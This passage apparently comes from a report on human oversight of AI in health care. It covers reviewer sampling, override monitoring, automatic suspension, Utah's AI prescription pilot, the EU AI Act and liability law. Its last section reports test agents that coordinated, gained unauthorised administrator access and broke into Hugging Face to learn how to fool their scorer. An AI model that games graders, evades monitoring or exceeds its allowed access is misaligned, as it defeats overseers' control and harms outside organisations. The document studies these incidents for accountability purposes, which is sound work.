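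The gap would probably be smaller in a clinic. Someone had already selected and written down the facts in these six cases, while a doctor with a real patient has to find out which facts matter. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance, and argues that the benefit may depend on how the advice fits into their work. Sánchez suggests that ease of checking explains much of the pattern. A doctor can quickly inspect a marked spot on a scan, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez calls this a hypothesis because no trial has tested it directly.

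Overrides can also add bias. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects evidence from American courts, where software estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Judges frequently overrode recommendations to release people, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score.

A fair comparison must also count the mistakes people make without software. Sánchez cites an estimate that about 5% of American outpatients, or 12 million adults a year, receive a wrong, missed or delayed diagnosis. Removing the reviewer may be reasonable for some narrow tasks. In a trial with 900 people with diabetes, software that looked for eye disease without a specialist checking its results detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. It met the standards the researchers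 had set in advance.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green uses this kind of evidence to argue that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Token human involvement can satisfy the rules against solely automated decisions, and the rules on discretion are based on the assumption that people override machines well. Under the documents that call for meaningful input, people should understand the system and avoid depending on it, but Green argues that explanations often make people trust wrong advice more and that automation bias persists even after training.

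Green argues that if people can't do what oversight rules ask, the rules do harm, partly by making flawed systems look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, in sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion as a safeguard, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score is useless unless it changes sentences, and if it does, it raises the concerns that worried the court. He thinks officials should improve or stop using any algorithm they don't trust without frequent overrides.

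Blame also moves down to front-line staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective, because they chose to put such a system into use. He adds that this shift of blame would be harmful even if human oversight worked well.

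Some evidence is more favourable to overseers. Green cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Sterz and colleagues call the overall record mixed, and treat the failures as problems with training, workload and job design that organisations can partly correct. Green accepts that some improvement is possible but doubts that it will be enough.

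Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. *Better Together* connects it with accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination. A patient may reasonably want a person to hear her case even if the outcome is no more accurate. This reply is persuasive only if that person can act on what the patient says. Otherwise, the conversation hides the problem that Green describes.

Green's advice to improve the algorithm or stop using it also fits some cases poorly. An algorithm might work well for most people but fail for a small, recognisable group, as Australia's tool did for people with motor neurone disease. Assessors who knew how fast the disease progresses could have corrected those cases while the department repaired the tool.

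Xu and colleagues note that, for high-risk systems, the European Union's AI Act requires developers to make oversight possible and organisations that use the systems to provide competent staff and adequate resources, rather than simply making clinicians responsible. This partly answers Green's objection in principle, but a clinician whose employer ignores the rule could still be blamed. Green would instead require agencies to justify the algorithm and prove that the planned oversight works before they adopt either.

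### From single cases to a whole programme

Routine case review seems most useful when the reviewer can check the answer quickly or has information the software lacks. Even an excellent reviewer will miss faults that appear only across many cases. Sánchez describes a commercial model that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Across 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time. They could notice the false alarms, but the missed cases produced no alert to review.

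Unequal error rates are similarly hard to see. Suppose ten reviewers each check 200 refusals a month, and a tenth of the files belong to minority patients. Ten percent of the refusals for minority patients are wrong, compared with 5% for everyone else. Even if every reviewer catches every error, each will find only about two wrong refusals among 20 minority files. With a 5% error rate, chance alone would produce two or more in about one month in four, so no reviewer has much reason to suspect anything. The pattern is clear only when someone adds up the ten reviewers' results and finds about 20 wrong refusals among 200 minority files. With a 5% error rate, chance would produce that many or more in fewer than one month in 200.

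A Swedish trial tested a whole breast screening programme by randomly assigning 105,934 women to either the usual reading by two radiologists or reading with AI support. Sánchez reports that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading, and reduced the radiologists' workload by 44%. A programme would save about as much work by dropping the second reader for nearly nine women in ten. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

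The Swedish trial compared radiologists with and without AI, and no women had their scans read by AI alone. It therefore shows that the combination worked well, but not how much harm the radiologists prevented by checking the AI. The benefit of human checking is also unknown for programmes that ration care, where reviewers may stop some wrong refusals but also delay treatment and introduce new errors. To measure the net effect, a health authority would have to compare similar districts with and without case review, and count the patients harmed by waiting as well as those harmed by a wrong decision.

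## How oversight can be made to work

A health authority that wants people to oversee its software has to decide, for example, how many cases a reviewer takes in a day, what she sees first and what happens when she finds a fault. Researchers have tested a few possible arrangements, but the case for the others rests mostly on arithmetic and experience in other fields.

### What checking a sample can find

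Suppose a system makes 3,000 decisions a day and 2% of them, or 60, are harmful. One reviewer checks 30 decisions chosen at random. She sees an average of 0.6 harmful decisions a day, and on about 55% of days (0.98³⁰) she sees none.

If a system makes 30,000 decisions over ten days and 2% are harmful, a reviewer who checks a sample of 300 can expect to find about six harmful ones. Her chance of finding none is only about 0.2%, so she will almost certainly learn that the system has a fault. But by then the system has made about 600 harmful decisions, and she has had the chance to correct only about six. Sampling can therefore reveal a systematic fault, but it cannot protect each patient. Checking every decision at her pace would take 100 reviewers.

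These figures assume that she recognises every harmful decision she sees. If she misses half of them, she finds about three harmful decisions in ten days, the same number that a perfect reviewer would find if the system made half as many. A low count can therefore mean that the system makes few harmful decisions or that the reviewer misses many of them.

How she picks the 30 files also matters. Suppose 150 of the 3,000 daily decisions concern people with a fast-moving disease, and all 60 harmful decisions fall on them. A random sample would include one or two of these patients a day. If she took all 30 files from this group, she would find about 12 harmful decisions on the first day. An authority could divide her time between a random sample, which gives a fair estimate of the overall rate, and patients for whom a mistake would be especially dangerous, although someone has to suspect the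 right group first.

### Helping reviewers to disagree

A daily cap on the number of files per reviewer can give reviewers enough time for each one. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, a reviewer can handle 30 files in six hours, so an insurer with ten reviewers could refuse at most 300 requests a day. If its software proposes 500 refusals, leaving the other 200 in a queue would replace wrong refusals with long waits. A law could instead treat a request as approved if nobody has reviewed it within 72 hours, and the insurer would then bear the cost of employing too few reviewers. The evidence for caps is mostly indirect. Nobody can judge a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but that doesn't show whether 30 files a day is a better limit than 60.

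Even a reviewer with plenty of time may follow the software because of automation bias. One remedy is for her to record her own decision before she sees the software's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who did this were less likely to agree with an AI tool afterwards, whether or not it was right. The method therefore makes reviewers more independent, though not necessarily more accurate. It also saves no time, so an authority would probably use it only for a sample of cases. That sample would show how often clinicians and the software disagree, a figure that Australia's health department has not published for its aged care tool.

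Planted test cases show whether reviewers notice errors. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into scans of real bags. Rare targets are easy to miss. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7% of the tools hidden in images when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Planted cases also help estimate how many real errors get through. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors in a month, her detection rate is 60%. If she also finds 30 real errors, there were probably about 50, and she missed about 20. This works only if the real errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones. Test writers can also include only the kinds of error they have thought of. The authority has to use invented patients or closed files, so that a missed test case hurts nobody.

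Tracking override rates takes less work than planting test cases because the software can record overrides automatically. If the software is wrong in 2% of cases, a careful reviewer should override it about 2% of the time, while someone who approves everything will never override it. But a reviewer who overrides 2% of cases at random has the same override rate as the careful one. Override rates can therefore expose rubber-stamping, but planted cases are also needed to check whether reviewers override the right cases.

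Employers can also use the figures to discourage disagreement. Australia's health department planned to monitor overrides so that it could stop improper ones, and naviHealth allegedly judged its staff by how closely they followed a prediction. The figures would be safer with someone who isn't responsible for savings. A minimum override rate would be a mistake, because staff could meet it by changing results that don't matter.

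An independent second reviewer can catch errors the first missed. If two reviewers each miss 30% of harmful decisions, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9%. If they tend to miss the same cases, the second adds little. Their mistakes are more likely to overlap if the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict or the software's score, or if the same manager pressures both. Even an independent second review may not be worth its cost. The Swedish breast screening programme, for example, found more cancers after AI replaced most second readings.

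### Appeals and results by group

Appeals can reveal far more errors than one reviewer. Suppose the 60 harmful decisions in the example of 3,000 are all refusals. If 12% of those patients appeal, the rate for refusals in Medicare Advantage, the insurer hears from about seven of them a day, compared with the 0.6 that the reviewer sees. If half appealed, it would hear from 30. A successful appeal also gets the patient the treatment, though perhaps late.

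An insurer can make appeals easy by stating the facts behind a refusal in plain language, letting a doctor or relative appeal on the patient's behalf, and continuing to pay for care that has already begun until the appeal is decided. Continued payment is probably the most valuable of these measures for a patient in a nursing facility. A successful appeal should also protect the patient from another refusal for a reasonable time. Dale Tetzloff's wife won her first appeal, but UnitedHealthcare refused again after 40 days.

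Appeals don't help people who never learn that there was a decision. The woman near the bottom of the heatwave list, for example, gets no refusal letter. To find such cases, an authority can compare admissions, deaths and waiting times across income groups, ethnic groups, regions and types of disability. The Federation of American Scientists points out that civil rights enforcement still relies largely on individual complaints, although harm from algorithms often appears only as a statistical pattern.

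The best evidence for this kind of monitoring is the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, who found the bias in the cost predictor by comparing the health of Black and White patients with the same score. *Executive decision support for managing AI risk in public health* (Ige and Fakuade, 2026) gives another example of what to look for. A model that predicts drug overdoses will do worse in marginalised communities if it learned mainly from people with insurance.

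Small groups are hard to monitor this way. Suppose a group receives 50 decisions a month and the usual error rate is 2%, or one error a month. Three errors would suggest that the rate has tripled, but chance alone produces three or more in about 8% of months. An authority that watches 20 such groups would see one or two false alarms a month on average. It can wait for several months of data, but if the rate really has tripled, the extra errors will harm patients while it waits.

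### Limits and automatic suspension

Limits on what a system may do work even when nobody is watching. An insurer can let software approve requests but not refuse them, or give an appeals agent no power to close a file. The nursing scheduler could not have improved its score by closing the villagers' files if the service had allowed only staff to close files. But every limit sends work back to people, which reduces the savings, and covers only dangers somebody has foreseen.

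Automatic suspension is meant for the remaining dangers. The authority chooses a measure of harm and sets a threshold in advance, and the system stops when the measure reaches it, without waiting for a manager to decide. Sona, Sanjith and colleagues (2026) propose such preset indicators for public health AI that monitors disease in *Beyond explainability*, but they have not tested them. Clinical trials have long had a related safeguard, in which an independent committee examines the results at intervals and can recommend ending the trial early if a treatment is hurting people.

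Choosing the level involves a trade-off. Take the reviewer who checks 300 random decisions every ten days, and suppose the authority will tolerate a harm rate of at most 1%. The table gives the chance that each of two possible rules would suspend the system at the end of a given ten-day period.

| Rule | If 1% of decisions are harmful | If 2% are harmful | If 5% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend at six or more harmful decisions | 8% | 56% | Over 99% |
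| Suspend at eight or more harmful decisions | 1% | 25% | 98% |

Both rules would stop a very bad system quickly. They differ more when the harm rate only doubles, to 2%. The stricter rule then takes 18 days on average to stop the system, which makes about 1,100 harmful decisions in that time. The looser rule takes 39 days and allows about 2,400. But the stricter rule would shut down an acceptable system about three times a year. A needless shutdown can harm patients too, so the authority needs a fallback, such as extra staff or temporary approval of all but the riskiest requests.

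A suspension rule also works only if someone can measure the harm in time. A missed cancer may take years to cause a death, so a rule based on deaths would act too late for a screening program. The rule in the table avoids that delay by counting bad decisions instead of bad outcomes, but it depends on the reviewer to judge those decisions correctly.

Another assumption is that the system does not conceal the harm. If the nursing service had counted missed visits only among open files, its scheduler would have removed the evidence by closing files, even without any intention to deceive, and the rule would never have stopped it. Basing the count on hospital admissions or an independent patient register would be safer, because the scheduler cannot change either. A capable AI agent with wide access to an authority's records would be harder to guard against, since it might also affect the audit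 sample.

Finally, someone needs both the authority and a reason to stop the system. A rule that stops it automatically reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a person sets the threshold, can raise it later and decides when to restart. If that person's bonus depends on the savings, they may abandon the rule after it first stops the system. Ige and Fakuade want public health agencies to decide before launch who is accountable for suspending or withdrawing a system. A regulator could also require insurers to get its consent before restarting one.

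### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals tests staged autonomy, in which a system needs less human approval as evidence about it accumulates. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
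| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone else | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agent works within fairly tight limits. It may renew only drugs on an agreed list, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and may not prescribe anything new or any controlled substance. Patients can ask for a human doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send a doubtful renewal back to one of Doctronic's doctors.

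Later accounts of the phases differ from the agreement. According to Deseret News (2026), the pilot can leave phase one only after at least 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes, or 2,250 in all, a much stricter test than the agreement's 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, which would be much weaker than the agreement's review of all of the next 1,000 patients.

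The pilot has progressed slowly. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills. But the pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) cites company data that journalists obtained from the state. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. If only completed renewals count towards the 2,250, phase one would take almost three years at that pace, and the agreement lasts 12 months. The state therefore probably hasn't relaxed the review, at least not for every class of drug, and the pilot has so far tested an agent whose work a doctor reviews.

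The early results contain both kinds of error. Out of every 1,000 requests in the first five months, the agent would have recommended about 720 renewals, and the first doctor to review them would have questioned about 65. It would have sent the other 280 requests to a doctor, who would have considered about 87 of these referrals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would reduce unnecessary referrals but could also increase renewals that a doctor would have stopped.

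Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with human doctors, but the rate from the first reviewers alone was 91%. When the first doctor withheld approval, a second reviewed the case, and the company counted the renewal as appropriate if the second doctor accepted it. This second review could only raise the agreement rate. A proper test of the agent would also require a second doctor to check some of the renewals that the first approved, without knowing the first doctor's decision.

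Nonalgorithmic also reports 13 renewals that raised safety concerns and on which both doctors disagreed with the AI. In phase one, a doctor can stop such a renewal before the patient gets the drug. In phase two, the doctor would see it only afterwards. Under the monthly sampling of phase three, reviewers would see about one of the 13 on average, and would have a 25% to 51% chance of missing them all. These 13 renewals may not have been serious errors. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that the disagreements up to then carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk".

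Nothing in the agreement suspends the pilot automatically. The agreement names several benchmarks, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. One benchmark is the share of requests the AI approves, which a company could improve by making the agent less careful. The state can end the pilot at any time for any reason, and the agreement becomes void if Doctronic fails to meet its obligations and cannot offer an adequate plan to correct the failure. But the agreement sets no level of harm, or of disagreement with doctors, at which the state would have to act. Doctronic must report harm to patients when it becomes aware of it, but a patient who falls ill after a bad renewal may well go to a hospital or family doctor not in contact with the company.

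The agent may also lack information it needs. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for thyroid disease, require blood tests for safe use. Nonalgorithmic cites an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* which says that public documents don't show whether the agent can see patients' laboratory results or doctors' notes, and that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The agent asks patients whether they have had these tests, but some will misremember.

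Doctronic argues in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. That is a fair point, because the agent may ask more questions than a busy clinic does. But Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's medical history or situation has changed after six months. To settle the matter, the state would have to compare the agent's renewals with ordinary ones, including how the patients fared.

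The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The board called for a suspension, which the state refused. News From The States reports that the AI policy office may change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. The office has since set up a working group with the board, and ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing the company's results.

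Utah is extending the approach. In *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, Stevens (2026) reports new trials in October that include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) adds that the acne system may issue first prescriptions, with a doctor reviewing every case. Utah has appointed outside evaluators from the start, which improves on the Doctronic pilot, where the company's own doctors produced the early results.

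### The European Union's oversight rules

Utah negotiated its safeguards with one company, whereas the European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets general duties for any system it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system.

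Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the developer and the regulator and suspend its use.

The two articles cover authority and knowledge well. They cover time less fully, since neither sets a maximum caseload, although "support" could include one. They don't require planted cases or a record of override rates. The duty to suspend has no numerical trigger, so it depends on someone inside the organisation admitting a problem. Article 14 requires two people to check a result separately only when a system identifies someone from biometric data, such as their face, and not when it ranks emergency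 patients.

Several health uses count as high-risk:

- AI in medical devices that need outside certification, such as much of the software that reads scans.
- Systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for health care.
- Systems that triage emergency patients or set priorities among emergency calls.
- Systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals' health or life insurance.

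Ige and Fakuade's claim that the Act puts most population-health AI in this class seems too broad. The list does not mention outbreak surveillance, and a private insurer's program for refusing claims doesn't clearly fall under any of its headings. A developer can also claim an exemption if a system on the list only does preparatory work for a human decision. But systems that profile individuals are not exempt, so a program that predicted each patient's recovery time would not qualify.

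The Act may not cover simple programs at all, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Cigna's code-matching program would probably be excluded. Australia's aged care algorithm is harder to classify, since it applies fixed rules but takes some of its weights from regression equations. If it did count as AI, a ban on overrides would be hard to reconcile with Article 14. California's broader law on coverage decisions avoids this uncertainty.

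European patients will have to wait for these protections. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most of the uses listed and in August 2027 for medical devices, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the group that includes medical devices. Systems already in use by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by a later deadline even if unchanged. A private hospital that installs an emergency triage system in early 2027, and never changes its design significantly, may therefore never have a duty under Article 26 to appoint a competent overseer.

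## Who is legally liable for what an AI system does

The AI Act requires a hospital to supervise high-risk software, but it doesn't entitle an injured patient to compensation. Patients have to seek that under older law, which courts mostly developed for careless people and faulty machines. Only four of the 50 countries in the World Health Organization's European survey had liability standards for AI in health care. Xu and colleagues point out that liability otherwise depends on the country, how regulators classify the software, the contracts between the parties and what each party did to cause the harm.

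Some software has no clear legal status. Xu and colleagues describe general-purpose AI tools that come to guide treatment because staff gradually start relying on them, although no regulator has certified them as medical devices. A hospital that is sued might truthfully say it never decided to use such a tool, but a court could still ask why it let its staff use one.

### Four routes to a person or company

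Every claim has to name a human or an organisation as the defendant, and the most general kind of claim is negligence. The patient has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and injured them as a result.

The nursing service's scheduler maximised visits per hour and so ignored the remote villages. The service probably owed a duty of care to patients whose files it had opened, although judges tend to be wary of telling a public body how to divide a fixed budget. A patient could show carelessness fairly easily, because the managers could have worked out the scheduler's effect on paper. If the program had learned its own formula, the patient would need an expert to say which tests a reasonable manager would have run. The expert would need the program's data and logs, which the defendants hold.

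Causation would be harder to prove. Suppose 50 of the 200 villagers went into hospital, and visits would have kept 20 of them at home. If nobody can tell which 20, each of the 50 can show only a 40% chance that the missed visit caused their admission. Civil courts generally require more than 50%, so all 50 could lose. If only 30 had gone into hospital, 20 of them avoidably, the probability would be 67% for each and all 30 could win.

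The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this rule in *Gregg v Scott* in 2005. A doctor had wrongly told a patient that a lump was harmless, and the delay cut the patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The patient lost by three votes to two because his chance had been below 50% even before the delay. Some American states instead compensate patients for the lost chance itself. Each of the 50 villagers would then receive 40% of full compensation, and the service would pay the equivalent of 20 full awards, which matches the harm it did.

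Under product liability, the patient does not have to prove carelessness, only that a product was defective and that the defect injured them. The scheduler's vendor would argue that its program did what the service asked. This defense is strong if the vendor sold a general tool and the service chose the measure, but weak if visits per hour was the default setting. In the United States, the patient may also have to argue that software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida accepted that argument for a chatbot app, to the extent that the claim concerned the app's design.

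An employer is liable for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. But software isn't staff, so the patient still has to identify an employee who did something wrong. The nurses did nothing wrong, since the villagers were never on their lists. The service is liable if its own employee configured the scheduler carelessly, but it may not be if a contractor's employee did, because organisations generally aren't liable for the wrongs of independent contractors.

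In 2013 the UK Supreme Court made it harder for organisations to avoid liability by using contractors, when it held that an education authority could be liable for a contractor's negligence in a school swimming lesson. The same reasoning extends to patients, who also depend on whoever has taken charge of their care. Even so, an organisation that hands more of its work to software has fewer employees whose mistakes could make it liable.

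A patient can also ask a court to review whether a public body acted lawfully. They have to show that the body acted unlawfully, for example by ignoring something it had to consider or by following an unfair procedure, but they don't have to prove an injury. If the patient wins, the court usually cancels the decision and makes the body decide again, without awarding compensation. Villagers who want a nurse might prefer a new decision to money. Patients of a private insurer mostly can't ask a court for this kind of review.

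Opacity is less of an obstacle here, because a public body may have a duty to understand its own software. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled against South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition, partly because the force had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The vendor kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not relieve the force of its duty.

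In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court held that a computer-generated letter was not a "decision", because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. The taxpayer who received it therefore couldn't hold the tax office to it. On that reasoning, a court might have no decision to review if no official looked at a schedule. Many Australian laws avoid this problem by treating a computer's decision as an official's.

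### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union has made product liability claims over AI systems easier. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* states that the directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. A scheduler installed in 2025 would normally remain under the 1985 law, and lawyers dispute whether that law covers software.

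Under the new rules, a patient who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, with some protection for trade secrets. Chambers' *Defective by design* lists three situations in which the court presumes that the product was defective:

- The defendant refuses to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
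- The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. In each case the manufacturer may try to prove otherwise.

If the scheduler's vendor withheld its logs, the villagers would no longer have to prove a defect. They might still fail to prove causation, because a 40% chance may not count as "likely". The presumption about safety rules will also be less useful for a while, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

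The Directive's preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The maker of Matthias's learning lift could therefore not escape liability by saying that the lift had changed since the sale, although a stranded executive would have no claim without an injury. Manufacturers do have a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence. It might protect a developer whose agent acquired an unwanted goal that no known test would have found, but it wouldn't help the scheduler's vendor.

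The Directive covers death, injury, and damage to property and personal data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. A family that paid for nursing care after an insurer's software wrongly denied coverage would get nothing if the patient wasn't physically harmed. The Directive also applies mainly to those who make or supply products, so it gives patients little recourse against a hospital that used a sound program carelessly.

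A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, including claims against organisations that use AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume a link between the defendant's fault and what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Patients who want to sue a careless hospital therefore depend on the negligence law of the member state they live in.

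### The defence that the AI did it

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* gives the text of the rule, which came from the bill AB 316. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, the state's labour federation supported the bill, while the technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

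California's AB 316 doesn't create a new kind of liability. Defendants can still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and they can still argue that someone else was more at fault. If an insurer's AI agent wrongly closed patients' appeals, the insurer couldn't defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own, but the insurer and the developer could still blame each other. The patient would still have to work out what each of them did.

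A federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, might go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Such a rule would matter most to people who never bought or used the system that harmed them. The proposal was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer in early December, so its terms may well change.

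### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The case did not involve patient care, but it is a good test of the law because no person ordered the attack and investigators have documented what the agents were trying to do.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, largely about how to cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack. For the investigation, two METR staff and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. With a lot of help from AI, they read the agents' messages and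 about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning.

The agents attacked another company mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Stealing the answers seems to have mattered less, because they had already worked out how to produce them. But they believed that the scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that had obtained its answer improperly. OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check, so they could have passed by handing in what they had.

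In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, but many joined anyway because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This looks like the habit that Gui found in coding models, but on a far larger scale.

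OpenAI's liability depends more on what it knew beforehand than on what the agents were trying to do. METR's chronology shows that agents gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system on 26 June and were already leaving one another messages there. On 4 July their activity caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some tests, reset the system and approved a restart on 7 July. The agents were exchanging messages again a day later. On 11 July hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, and on 13 July Hugging Face shut out those that remained.

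OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the main model was an internal prototype the company never meant to release, and that the security firm CrowdStrike helped check the findings. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI said it was isolating its tests more strictly, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached five customer datasets.

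California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained access to other organisations' systems, including foreign government databases of sensitive health information, and that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

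*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations yet. OpenAI will probably find it hard to explain the restart on 7 July, since the agents had misused the same system less than two weeks earlier. It could answer that it had investigated and fixed the weakness it knew about, and that nobody expected an attack on an outside company.

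Bonta relies on two laws that don't require the state to prove causation one victim at a time, as the villagers must. One forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares. But OpenAI can argue that a break-in at one company isn't an injury to the public. Bonta answers that such testing endangers anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet.

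### What each forum could demand

Several bodies have asked OpenAI to explain itself, or could do so, and they have very different powers.

| Forum | What it can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research | Only what OpenAI agrees to share | They can't compel or punish |
| California court | Evidence under oath, changes in practice, penalties and profits | The state must first prove a violation |
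| European Commission | Information, and fines of up to 3% of yearly sales | The AI Act exempts research |
| A court, if Hugging Face sued | Compensation, and evidence relevant to its loss | The companies could settle in private |

OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and could remove non-public information from METR's report. The terms also excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how the agents' behaviour arose in training, which are the questions a court would most want answered. METR states that it disclosed any other important removals by OpenAI, and that it took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgements while drafting.

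Even so, METR learned a great deal. California can issue subpoenas, but its complaint says OpenAI answered them with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that description is fair, OpenAI gave a fuller account to an invited evaluator that couldn't punish it than to a state official who could. Bovens treats the possibility of a sanction as part of accountability, but here that possibility may have made OpenAI more guarded. A court can order the company to disclose more, though this may take years.

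The penalties California is seeking may also be small. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000. The total would be much higher if the judge counted every misleading statement to every customer. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, could affect the company far more.

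The European Commission's AI Office has sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin (2026) recounts in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

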